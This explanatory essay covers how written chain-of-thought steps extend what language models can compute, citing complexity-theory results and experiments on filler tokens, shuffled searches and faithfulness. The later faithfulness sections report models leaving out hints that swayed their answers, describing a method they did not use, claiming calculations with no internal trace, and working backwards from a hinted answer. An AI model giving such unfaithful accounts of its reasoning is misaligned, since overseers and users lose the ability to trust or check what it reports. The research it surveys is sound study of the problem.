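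The network's internal activity can be recomputed from the text, because the weights are fixed and the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Systems usually store the activity to save time, but if somebody kept only the text, the same network could read it again, recreate the activity apart from tiny rounding differences, and carry on. By contrast, a person who returns to a half-finished sum after a week still has the page but may have forgotten what they were thinking.

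The activity also moves in only one direction, which McClelland regards as an important difference from the brain. A later token can't change the activity at an earlier one. The written loop partly makes up for this, because the model can write a corrected version and then read it. This is slower than settling, and the model must first detect that something needs correcting.

Information can be more useful to a model in the text than in the weights. McClelland's slides describe a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues on the "reversal curse". The researchers trained models on made-up facts in one order, such as a description followed by a name. In one version, the models were right 96.7% of the time when the question followed the same order and 0.1% of the time when it was reversed. This failure resembles the lack of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected from networks, but it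 did not arise when the facts were in the prompt as symbols. McClelland draws a different lesson, that AI models may need something like the brain's separate system for learning new facts quickly.

### Giving the text something to run into

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* emphasises that people and other animals perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. A chain of thought can proceed without any contact with such a world. If the model writes 7 × 6 = 48, nothing stops it, and the next line will build on the mistake.

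The same is true of a person working on paper, who can write 48 as easily as 42. So for arithmetic and logic, the two arrangements are closer than this objection suggests. The difference is larger for the 1986 game player, whose opponent actually replied, and for Zhang and Norman's coffee cups, which made certain moves impossible.

DeepSeek's model did get feedback from outside its own text during training, when a compiler and test cases checked whether its programs worked. But that feedback reached the model only as rewards that changed its weights. To respond to the world while working on a problem, a model needs a scaffold, which is surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and checks.

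A code interpreter is the simplest example. The model writes a short program, the scaffold runs it, and the result goes into the text for the next forward pass. The model doesn't control the result, which may be an error message when the model had predicted 1692. In the terms of the 1986 proposal, the model no longer has to imagine what the computer will do, because the real computer supplies the input.

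If the scaffold lets a model edit files, the model has something more like paper to work on. It can replace a line, delete a paragraph or rearrange a table, and then read the new version. It can also put something in a file and return to it much later. The record of its actions still only grows, but the model can revise or shorten the work in the file.

A proof checker such as Lean is stricter than either. It rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from the rules, however convincing that step looks. This makes it much closer to the coffee cups than to paper, because the rules are built into what the model is working with. The model still has to find the steps, and somebody has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

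Researchers disagree about what the use of such tools shows about the model itself. *Can Large Language Models Act as Symbolic Reasoners?* (2024) took the widespread use of prompting methods and outside symbolic programs as a sign that language models can't do symbolic reasoning without external guidance. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* replies, in effect, that people can't either. Mathematicians write equations and check them with software, and we still regard them as the ones doing the mathematics. The 1986 account supports this reply, because it held that reasoning networks normally need external symbols. That still leaves open how much of the credit for an answer belongs to the network and how much to the tools.

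## What do written steps let a network compute?

Written steps help a language model partly because they let it perform more operations in sequence, each needing the result of the last. The number of these operations is called serial depth. A single forward pass allows only a fixed serial depth, but a model that writes and rereads its own text can add more for as long as the text continues.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

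Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Somebody reads out a list of swaps and asks where each cup ends up. With six swaps, the answer looks like this:

| Swap the cups in places | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 4 and 5 | D A E C B |

The last swap moves B and C only because earlier swaps put those cups in places 4 and 5. Someone working down the table needs each row before writing the next, so 1,000 swaps take them 1,000 operations in sequence.

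A team could do it faster. One person combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while another combines the next two, and so on. In the next round they combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. The serial depth of the problem is therefore much smaller than the length of the list, but it still grows by one round each time the list doubles. Nobody knows how to stop this growth without an enormous team.

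### Why a forward pass runs out of stages

Most language models are transformers, a kind of layered network. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the current token and, through attention, at earlier ones. A result from layer 3 can therefore reach layer 4 at the same token or a later one, but not layers 1 to 3 at any token. A longer text adds calculations that run in parallel, but the number of sequential stages stays the same.

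Suppose a network has four layers, and each can carry out one swap. It gets as far as D C E B A and has no layers left for the last two swaps. If its layers combined swaps in pairs, as the team did, they could handle at most 16 swaps.

Suppose the network writes down D C E B A. The row becomes part of the input to the next pass, so it enters at the bottom layer and all four layers can process it. In an ordinary transformer, this is the only way for a result from the top layer to reach the lower layers at a later position. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe writing down a result as resetting its depth to zero. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, say that the network's "effective depth" becomes proportional to the length of what it writes.

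What the network writes matters, because extra passes alone don't return any result to the first layer. Wei and colleagues found that replacing the working with an equally long row of dots gave no better results than answering directly. Li and colleagues think their theory explains this finding.

Engineers can also add depth by running the same layers repeatedly on the network's own activity, which is a form of latent reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. So a network can gain depth from a loop that doesn't run through written symbols.

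### What a fixed number of layers can't do

Theorists prove limits on transformers by comparing them with circuits, which pass bits through simple gates to produce a single bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The depth stays the same however long the input is, and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs.

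A transformer is also wide and shallow, and theorists have proved that a circuit of this kind can reproduce its forward pass. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought support this conclusion.

The cup problem belongs to NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, as the team's number of rounds did. In 1986, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length without writing out steps.

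The number five matters because the possible rearrangements of four or fewer cups have a simpler mathematical structure, and shallow circuits can track them. Addition is easier for a similar reason. Unlike the order of swaps, the order of the numbers in a sum makes no difference, so a network can count how often each number appears and work from the counts.

### What the written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it can write before answering:

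| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most the class L, problems that need very little memory |
| about n | every regular language, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| any fixed power of n | exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one reading. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can track them, and a transformer can do so with about one written step for each swap. With more steps, the transformer can solve systems of linear equations or work out whether one place can be reached from another through a network of one-way streets.

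The general result, for t(n) written steps, is:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. The left side means a transformer can solve anything a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps. The right side means a Turing machine with about t(n) squares of tape, plus a little more, can solve anything the transformer can.

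The proof of the left side shows how a network can use a page it can only add to. Each token records one change to the Turing machine's tape, including the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find out what is on a square, the network looks back for the most recent change to it. It never has to erase anything, because later entries override earlier ones. Bechtel had suggested that a person's head might contain only the part of a Turing machine that reads and writes, with the tape outside. The proof shows that a transformer can serve as that part.

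Li and colleagues used circuits instead. Suppose a circuit applies NOT to its first input and then AND to the result and the second input. Given 0 and 1, the transformer writes 1 for the first gate, then uses that 1 and the second input to write 1 for the second gate. By writing one token for each gate, a shallow transformer can reproduce a circuit of any depth. With polynomially many steps, it can solve any problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve.

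A very short chain of written steps adds little. If a model writes ten yes-or-no marks, it could have written only 1,024 different texts, and a wide circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. Each further mark doubles the number of possible texts, so this method soon becomes impractical. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before.

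The steps in these proofs can look much like schoolwork. Feng and colleagues studied arithmetic with brackets, using numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. If the numbers go from 0 to 6, for instance, 18 becomes 4, and a calculation might run:

```
(2 + 4) × (6 − 3)
= 6 × (6 − 3)
= 6 × 3
= 4
```

Each line carries out one operation and copies the rest. The researchers proved that a five-layer transformer of fixed width can write such calculations correctly for expressions of any length. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer that answers directly can't evaluate these expressions with any fixed number of layers, unless its width grows faster than every power of the input length. The same holds for systems of linear equations, except that four layers are enough with written steps.

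They also proved that recurrent networks of fixed size can't solve these problems using the same written steps. These networks, including Jordan's and Elman's designs, carry a fixed amount of activity from one token to the next. A long expression presumably won't fit into that activity, and the network can't look back at the text as a transformer can. Writing the steps down is therefore not enough, because the network also has to be able to reread the text, as in the 1986 account.

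### Assumptions about precision and size

The theorems describe simplified transformers, and they depend on how precisely the network stores numbers. Most assume "log precision", in which the number of bits used to store each number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. This is just enough to number every position in the text, which takes about 20 bits for a million tokens. Real systems often use 16 or 32 bits, so the assumption is fairly realistic.

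The theory still has a gap because computers round after each addition, whereas the original proof of the TC⁰ limit assumed that the network adds many numbers exactly and rounds at the end. Li and colleagues proved the limit with rounding at each step for fixed-point numbers, which keep the same number of digits after the point. They left open the case of floating-point numbers, which real systems use.

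Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results, unlike the limits, need a few further changes to the network. Attention has to be shared equally among the tokens it selects, each token's attention has to exclude the token itself, and layers have to be able to rescale part of their input separately. These changes are small, but they mean the proofs of these results describe a close relative of a standard transformer.

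In Li and colleagues' construction, the network needs a different set of weights for each input length, and its width must grow slowly with that length so that it can tell the positions apart. Showing that one fixed model can handle every length would be a stronger result, and closer to how people use language models.

### Did anyone settle the conjectures in 2026?

AI systems solved several famous problems in complexity theory in 2026, but as of November nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), a paper from that month, still describes it as a major open problem to prove even that some function needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits two layers deep. A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would solve this problem too, because it would show that some function needs more than polynomially many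 gates at every fixed depth.

The nearest success was probably Anthropic's computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a version of the P versus NP question for circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist whose blog includes *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), thinks the proof is a major step but gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson notes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) and earlier posts that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October did not include P ≠ NP. They did include L = BPL, which means randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but this doesn't decide whether written steps help transformers.

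Beliefs that theorists have not proved call for some caution. In October of the same year, Aaronson reported that AI models had helped refute two conjectures, each about half a century old, about the fastest possible algorithms, and then a third, the exponential time hypothesis. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be the same, a shallow network could track the cups, though it might still be unable to solve the harder problems in P without written steps.

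Some of the theory doesn't depend on unproven conjectures. Li and colleagues proved that, without written steps, a transformer whose precision stays constant as its input grows can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without MAJORITY gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s, but a transformer can if it writes one step per bit, noting "even" or "odd" as it goes. For more general transformers, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with proving in 2024 the first unconditional limits on models with several layers, based on how much information attention can move between positions.

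### What trained networks did

All these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out about their own results. The limits hold however the network is trained, since it can't learn to do something that no setting of its weights would allow.

Li and colleagues tested whether small transformers could learn the cup problem, using random rearrangements of five objects instead of single swaps. They trained the networks in three ways:

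- One group learned to give the final arrangement directly.
- Another learned to write the arrangement after each step, so that each arrangement became input for the next.
- A third learned to predict the intermediate arrangements while reading the problem, but never received them as input.

Written steps give a network more to learn from as well as more depth. The third group had the extra information without the depth, to rule out the information alone as the explanation. Each network trained on 64 million problems, in a million rounds of 64 new problems each.

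Networks that couldn't read back their intermediate results mostly got about 20% right, the score expected from guessing one of five places. Only the networks that wrote out the steps could do the task well. The researchers counted a written answer as correct only if every token was correct, a stricter test than Bechtel's, where each line of a derivation counted separately.

The experiments included three other tasks for comparison. The first was adding numbers with wrap-around, which shallow circuits can do. Shallow networks learned this without written steps, at least for moderately long inputs, though writing steps still helped. The second was working out the output of a circuit. The third was squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division each time. Starting from 3 and dividing by 101, this gives 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54. Cryptographers rely on the belief that, for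 suitably chosen large numbers, nobody can get the final result much faster than by doing every squaring in turn. The numbers in the experiment were too small to meet those conditions, but the networks still did poorly on the task without written steps and much better with them.

Feng and colleagues found much the same with arithmetic, equations and two problems about sequences. Transformers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while those that learned to write the steps could learn entire solutions. They also did well on inputs longer than any in training, which suggests they had learned a procedure.

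This is good evidence that the theoretical difference matters in practice for small networks. But the researchers designed the steps and trained the networks to copy them, so the experiments don't show that a network could discover useful steps for itself. The researchers also tested each problem separately instead of using a general language model.

The theorems also don't show that a large model would fail at the same tasks. If each layer combined rearrangements in pairs, a network with 30 layers could in principle handle a list of a billion swaps. The theorems prove that some list is too long for the network, but people may never need a list that long. If a large network fails on a short list, the more likely reason is that it didn't learn the efficient method in training.

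### Multiplication is a different case

Rumelhart and colleagues used 343 times 822 as their example of a problem that needs a serial process. The theorems don't prove them right, because multiplication is in TC⁰. Li and colleagues note that shallow circuits can multiply two numbers of any length and add up a long column of numbers. They also prove that transformers with enough width and log precision can compute anything in TC⁰ without written steps. So for any given number of digits, there is a shallow transformer that can output the product of two numbers directly.

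For three-digit numbers this is obvious even without a theorem, since a large enough network could store the answers to all 810,000 ordered pairs. The 1986 remark was also about a settling network, which can keep updating for as long as it needs to, so the limit on a fixed number of layers doesn't apply to it directly. But the network was assumed in 1986 to settle within a few tenths of a second, and nerve cells are slow, so it can't have many stages either. The remark was an observation about what people can see at a glance, and the theorems neither prove nor refute it.

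Language models nevertheless had trouble with multiplication. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In the same year, Yuntian Deng and colleagues found that with two four-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right about 5% of the time if it answered directly and about 75% of the time if it wrote out the working. With five-digit numbers, writing out the working raised its accuracy from zero to a little under 50%. Merrill and Sabharwal also cite Dziri's finding that GPT-4 did worse on problems with more steps that depended on one another.

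These scores come from an earlier generation of models. Aaronson describes an internal OpenAI model that attempted about 4,000 open mathematical problems in 2026 and solved roughly 10% of them, using about three hours of heavy computation for each one it solved. The networks and their training also improved, so we can't easily tell how much of the progress came from longer chains of thought.

Since a shallow network could in principle multiply, the benefit of written steps in 2023 must have come largely from what the models had learned. Following the written method requires only small products and sums, which appear many times in a model's training text. Answering directly requires a much less familiar procedure that works on all the digits at once. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* also describes research that separated planning a solution from carrying out its steps. According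 to the paper, much of the benefit of a chain of thought came from carrying out the steps, although external symbolic solvers carried them out better than the models did.

### Learning from neighbouring facts

Written steps can help even when a problem needs little serial depth. In *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023), Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman traced this to the structure of training text. Facts about closely related things tend to appear together, while facts about distantly related things rarely do.

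Suppose rain makes the road wet 90% of the time, and the road is wet 10% of the time without rain. The bus is late 80% of the time when the road is wet and 20% of the time when it is dry. It rains on half of all days. A network has read many reports that mention both the rain and the road, and many that mention both the road and the bus, but none that mention both the rain and the bus. Somebody tells the network that it is raining and asks whether the bus will be late.

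The network has never seen rain and buses together, so it may fall back on how often buses are late in general, which is 50% of the time. If it first writes down the state of the road, it can use what it has learned about each neighbouring pair:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Over many attempts, it will therefore predict a late bus 74% of the time, which is correct. The calculation has only two steps, so a forward pass has plenty of layers for it, but the network hasn't learned to connect the two ends directly.

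Prystawski and colleagues proved a result of this kind for chains of variables, then trained transformers on artificial data in which each example showed only a few neighbouring variables. Writing out the intermediate variables made the networks' estimates more accurate for pairs of variables that had never appeared together. This advantage largely disappeared when the training examples didn't group neighbouring variables together.

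This explanation fits the 1986 account of multiplication better than serial depth does, because the written method also reaches an unfamiliar answer through small sums the person already knows.

### How many problems are really serial?

The importance of serial depth depends on how many real problems need it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that four broad kinds of problem are inherently serial, meaning that later steps depend on earlier ones in ways that no shortcut can avoid without losing correctness:

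- cellular automata, in which each cell in a grid repeatedly changes according to the state of its neighbours
- the motion of many bodies that pull on one another
- decisions made in sequence, where each choice affects the next
- answering mathematical questions

If the hypothesis is right, a wider network or more parallel processors can't replace the steps in these cases. The computation needs more depth, which can come from more layers, a loop inside the network or a longer written text.

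The paper gives two limits on this claim. First, the claim concerns the hardest cases of each problem, and many practical cases may be easier. In the cups example, if every swap on the list is between places 1 and 2, it is enough to check whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Second, a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough, as a rough forecast of a planet's position often is.

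Mathematics is probably the least certain of the four. Some problems need long calculations, but an expert may recognise a familiar pattern and skip most of the steps, as the 1986 authors thought chess experts do. The number of steps a person or model writes therefore shows how they solved the problem, but not how many steps the problem required.

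## Does the written text do the reasoning, or does the network do it inside?

A language model that writes "7 × 6 = 42" while calculating 47 × 36 = 1692 may need that line, or it may be able to get the answer without writing it. Researchers have investigated this by changing what models write and, more recently, by looking inside the networks.

Whether the written text causes the answer is a separate question from whether it describes the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test the first by altering the text, but they can test the second only by learning something about the computation. A model could work out a sum internally and then write down the same steps, so that the text was accurate but had no effect on the answer. It could also write an argument that determined its answer, but leave out the remark in the prompt that led to the argument.

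The 1986 proposal that people reason by writing symbols and reading them depends mainly on the symbols affecting what comes next. The symbols don't have to be a complete record of what goes on in the head.

### Tampering with the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four kinds of change that later studies have mostly built on:

| Change | If it makes a difference | If it makes none |
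|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short and ask for the answer | the missing steps mattered | the model could already reach its answer |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | the model uses what it has written | it ignores the step, or corrects it |
| Reword the text | the exact wording carried something besides its meaning | the meaning was enough |
| Replace the text with dots | the content mattered | the model didn't need the text, or needed only the extra room |

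They applied these changes to a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong answer.

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the text hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots was no better than answering immediately. So where the text helped this model, it seems to have done so through its meaning.

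Text can also affect answers without improving them much. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the model's answers depended on its text more than they did on any other question set except algebra, but the text raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Larger models generally relied on the text less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the one with 175 billion. Models also relied on the text less when addition problems were easier. This is probably because a better network can answer more questions directly, like the chess expert in the 1986 account.

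### Sentences that set the course

Cutting the text short can miss the importance of a plan. If a model has just written a plan to convert a number to decimal, and the researcher makes it answer before it has done the conversion, the answer will probably be wrong, even though the plan may be why the model would have got it right if it had continued.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how individual sentences in a chain of thought affect the final answer. They stopped the model before a given sentence, had it continue to an answer 100 times, and compared those answers with the ones it reached after writing the sentence. They counted only continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning. They studied 20 chains of thought, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

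In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed toward 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without the leading zero in 0110. At its thirteenth sentence, the model started converting the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually being right rose sharply. It got 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Because this conflicted with 20, it checked its arithmetic, then wrote that leading zeros don't count.

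Across the 20 chains, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer. Sentences that did calculations had less, although they produced the largest changes when the researchers demanded an answer immediately. Presumably the calculations matter too, but once the model has chosen a plan, it does them in nearly every continuation. This is good evidence that some sentences steer the model, but it comes from only ten problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

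Sentences late in a chain of thought may have less effect on the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps and uses the term "reasoning horizon" for the point where their influence on the answer peaks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a finding by Ye and colleagues that tokens beyond this horizon have less and less effect. So a chain of thought can contain both text the model needs and text it doesn't.

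### Dots in place of words

Dots let the network do extra computation even though they carry no information, because the network still runs all its layers at each dot and later positions can use the resulting activity.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use this room. Their main task was to decide whether a list of two-digit items contains three whose first digits add up to a number ending in zero and whose second digits do too. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three items have first digits 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and second digits 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A small four-layer network got every answer right with dots but failed on harder lists without them, even after five times as much training.

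The dots suit this task because the network can divide the work among them. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of items, and the next can check whether a third item completes the sum. The network can do this at all the dots at the same time. It learned to do so only when its training also included written steps that it could carry out in parallel. Ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which later steps used earlier results, didn't teach it to use dots. Dots also don't remove the limit on serial depth.

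Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), models had to answer competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, got 45% right. When the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, it got 51%, and repeating the problem five times helped equally. With 12,000 tokens for written reasoning, it got about 91%, so filler improved its score by only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did. But several OpenAI models gained nothing from filler, and on a separate set of arithmetic problems filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

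Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what happens at the filler positions. DeepSeek V3, an earlier model than R1, improved on four kinds of question:

| Example | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|
| the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
| the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% | 24% |
| the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% | 70% |
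| a short system of equations | 31% | 61% |

The researchers read each layer's activity by passing it directly to the part of the network that chooses output tokens. This gives the token the network would favour if it stopped at that layer. In the second kind of question, the first atomic number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared, but the sum was missing.

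They also tested whether the model uses this activity. They took two questions that differed only in the fact to be recalled, and copied the activity at the dots from the first into the second. On average, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of tokens, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The activity at the dots therefore affects the answer, though it isn't the only thing that does.

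With written steps, each intermediate result appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the results appeared in successive layers, in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues conclude that processing with dots is more like a single pass with extra room than like a written solution.

### Steps from the wrong maze

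Dots are obviously empty. A stranger possibility is that text which looks like reasoning can help even when it is about a different problem.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some networks learned to write out a search before giving the path, using A\*, a standard algorithm that explores the squares that seem most likely to lie on a short route. Each line recorded a square, its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance from the goal, so a program could check whether every step was valid. Other networks trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but the researchers paired each maze with a search from a different one.

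On mazes of the kind they had trained on, networks that gave only the path were right 10% of the time, those trained on the proper searches 79.9%, and those trained on the shuffled searches 83.3%. The networks trained on shuffled searches never wrote a valid search. With a different training set, the network trained on shuffled searches was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on proper searches. Reinforcement learning later raised the accuracy of the network trained on proper searches to 89.1% as well, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

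These results count against the assumption that text improves answers only by stating the right steps. The networks may have learned to use the irrelevant searches as filler and found the path internally. The shuffled searches had a regular form, and the researchers suspect that this consistency matters more than meaning. Accuracy fell when they shuffled only a few of the searches and recovered as they shuffled more.

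It is hard to generalise from this experiment to a model that writes out a calculation in words. These networks had about 380 million weights and were trained only on mazes of one size. The result was similar when the researchers further trained an existing model with 8 billion weights, but that training was also specialised for mazes. Irrelevant text can't supply the intermediate results when a problem, such as tracking the five cups, needs more steps in sequence than the network has layers.

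### Does the text mention what mattered?

To test whether a model's chain of thought describes its computation, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a large test of this kind in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

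Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The company and training method predicted the rate better than the model's size did. The measurement is uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

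Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused incomplete descriptions of a model's reasoning with false ones. A chain that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in what it does say. They replaced chains that didn't mention the hint with three dots, leaving the hint in the question. For one small model and one kind of hint, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so the text had been affecting the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence passed through the text. The hint led the model to write a different argument, which led it to a different answer.

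Their other evidence is weaker. When they let a model try 16 times, it mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, which they take as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor in only one chain out of eight would still reach about 88%. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, not that it usually does. With less conspicuous hints, such as black squares marking an answer, more tries made little difference.

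### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Tests with hints show only what the text leaves out. To find out whether the network actually carries out the steps in the text, researchers have to identify the steps it takes internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers did this for a simple sum.

Claude answered 36 + 59 without writing any working. The researchers found two processes running in parallel. One estimated how large the answer was, and the other worked out its last digit. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, an estimate in the low to middle nineties is enough to give 95. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

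Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to learn to add within a forward pass without such guidance. Claude gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have caused the answer. If Claude had written out the columns first, it might well have used the carry it wrote. The case shows that a model can describe a method it hasn't used, but it doesn't show that written working usually plays no part in reaching the answer.

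Anthropic also examined reasoning that came before the answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step corresponding to the square root of 64, matching the text. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but they found no sign of one. They could have missed it, because their method captures only part of the network's activity. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account of these cases, which come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model for its time.

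Some internal reasoning goes through recognisable steps. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, it answered "Sacramento". Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, describes another case in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, all in one forward pass. The 8 and 14 are patterns of activity inside the model, which never writes them down.

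### Removing the steps one at a time

These internal methods developed during ordinary training. A network can also start with a written method and then learn to work without the writing, which is the order described for people in 1986.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a small model, GPT-2 Small, to multiply with written steps. They then removed tokens from the beginning of the steps, a few at a time, and continued the training after each removal. The digits are in reverse order, so that 12 × 34 becomes 21 × 43, and the steps 48 + 360 = 408 become 84 + 063 = 804:

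| Stage | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model no longer writes the first 8 tokens but still needs them to get the rest right, so it has to work them out internally. By the last stage, it has to work out everything internally. For two nine-digit numbers, this meant removing about 246 tokens. Removing tokens twice as fast gave worse results.

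| Training | 4 digits × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps throughout | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only, from the start | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The networks in the second and third rows are the same size and answer in the same way. The network was therefore capable of multiplying directly all along, and the written steps helped it learn how. With nine-digit numbers, multiplying directly was also 11 times as fast as writing the steps.

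The method worked less well on word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of GSM8K's problems with written steps and 51% after the researchers removed the steps. That was still better than the 38% it solved when trained on answers alone.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines what a network trained by gradual removal computes. The difficulty is that a digit in the middle of a product depends on digits all over the problem. In 343 × 822 = 281,946, the 9 comes from three products:

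3 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 8 = 38

Adding the 1 carried from the previous column makes 39, which gives the 9. All six digits of the problem contribute to that 9. The network had learned these connections. It computed products of digit pairs at earlier positions and used attention to retrieve them when computing a later digit. Networks trained only on answers had not learned to do this.

The stored products serve the same purpose as the rows a child writes on the page, so part of the written method remains inside the network. But the network gathers the products it needs for each digit of the answer, whereas a child writes out whole rows and then adds them.

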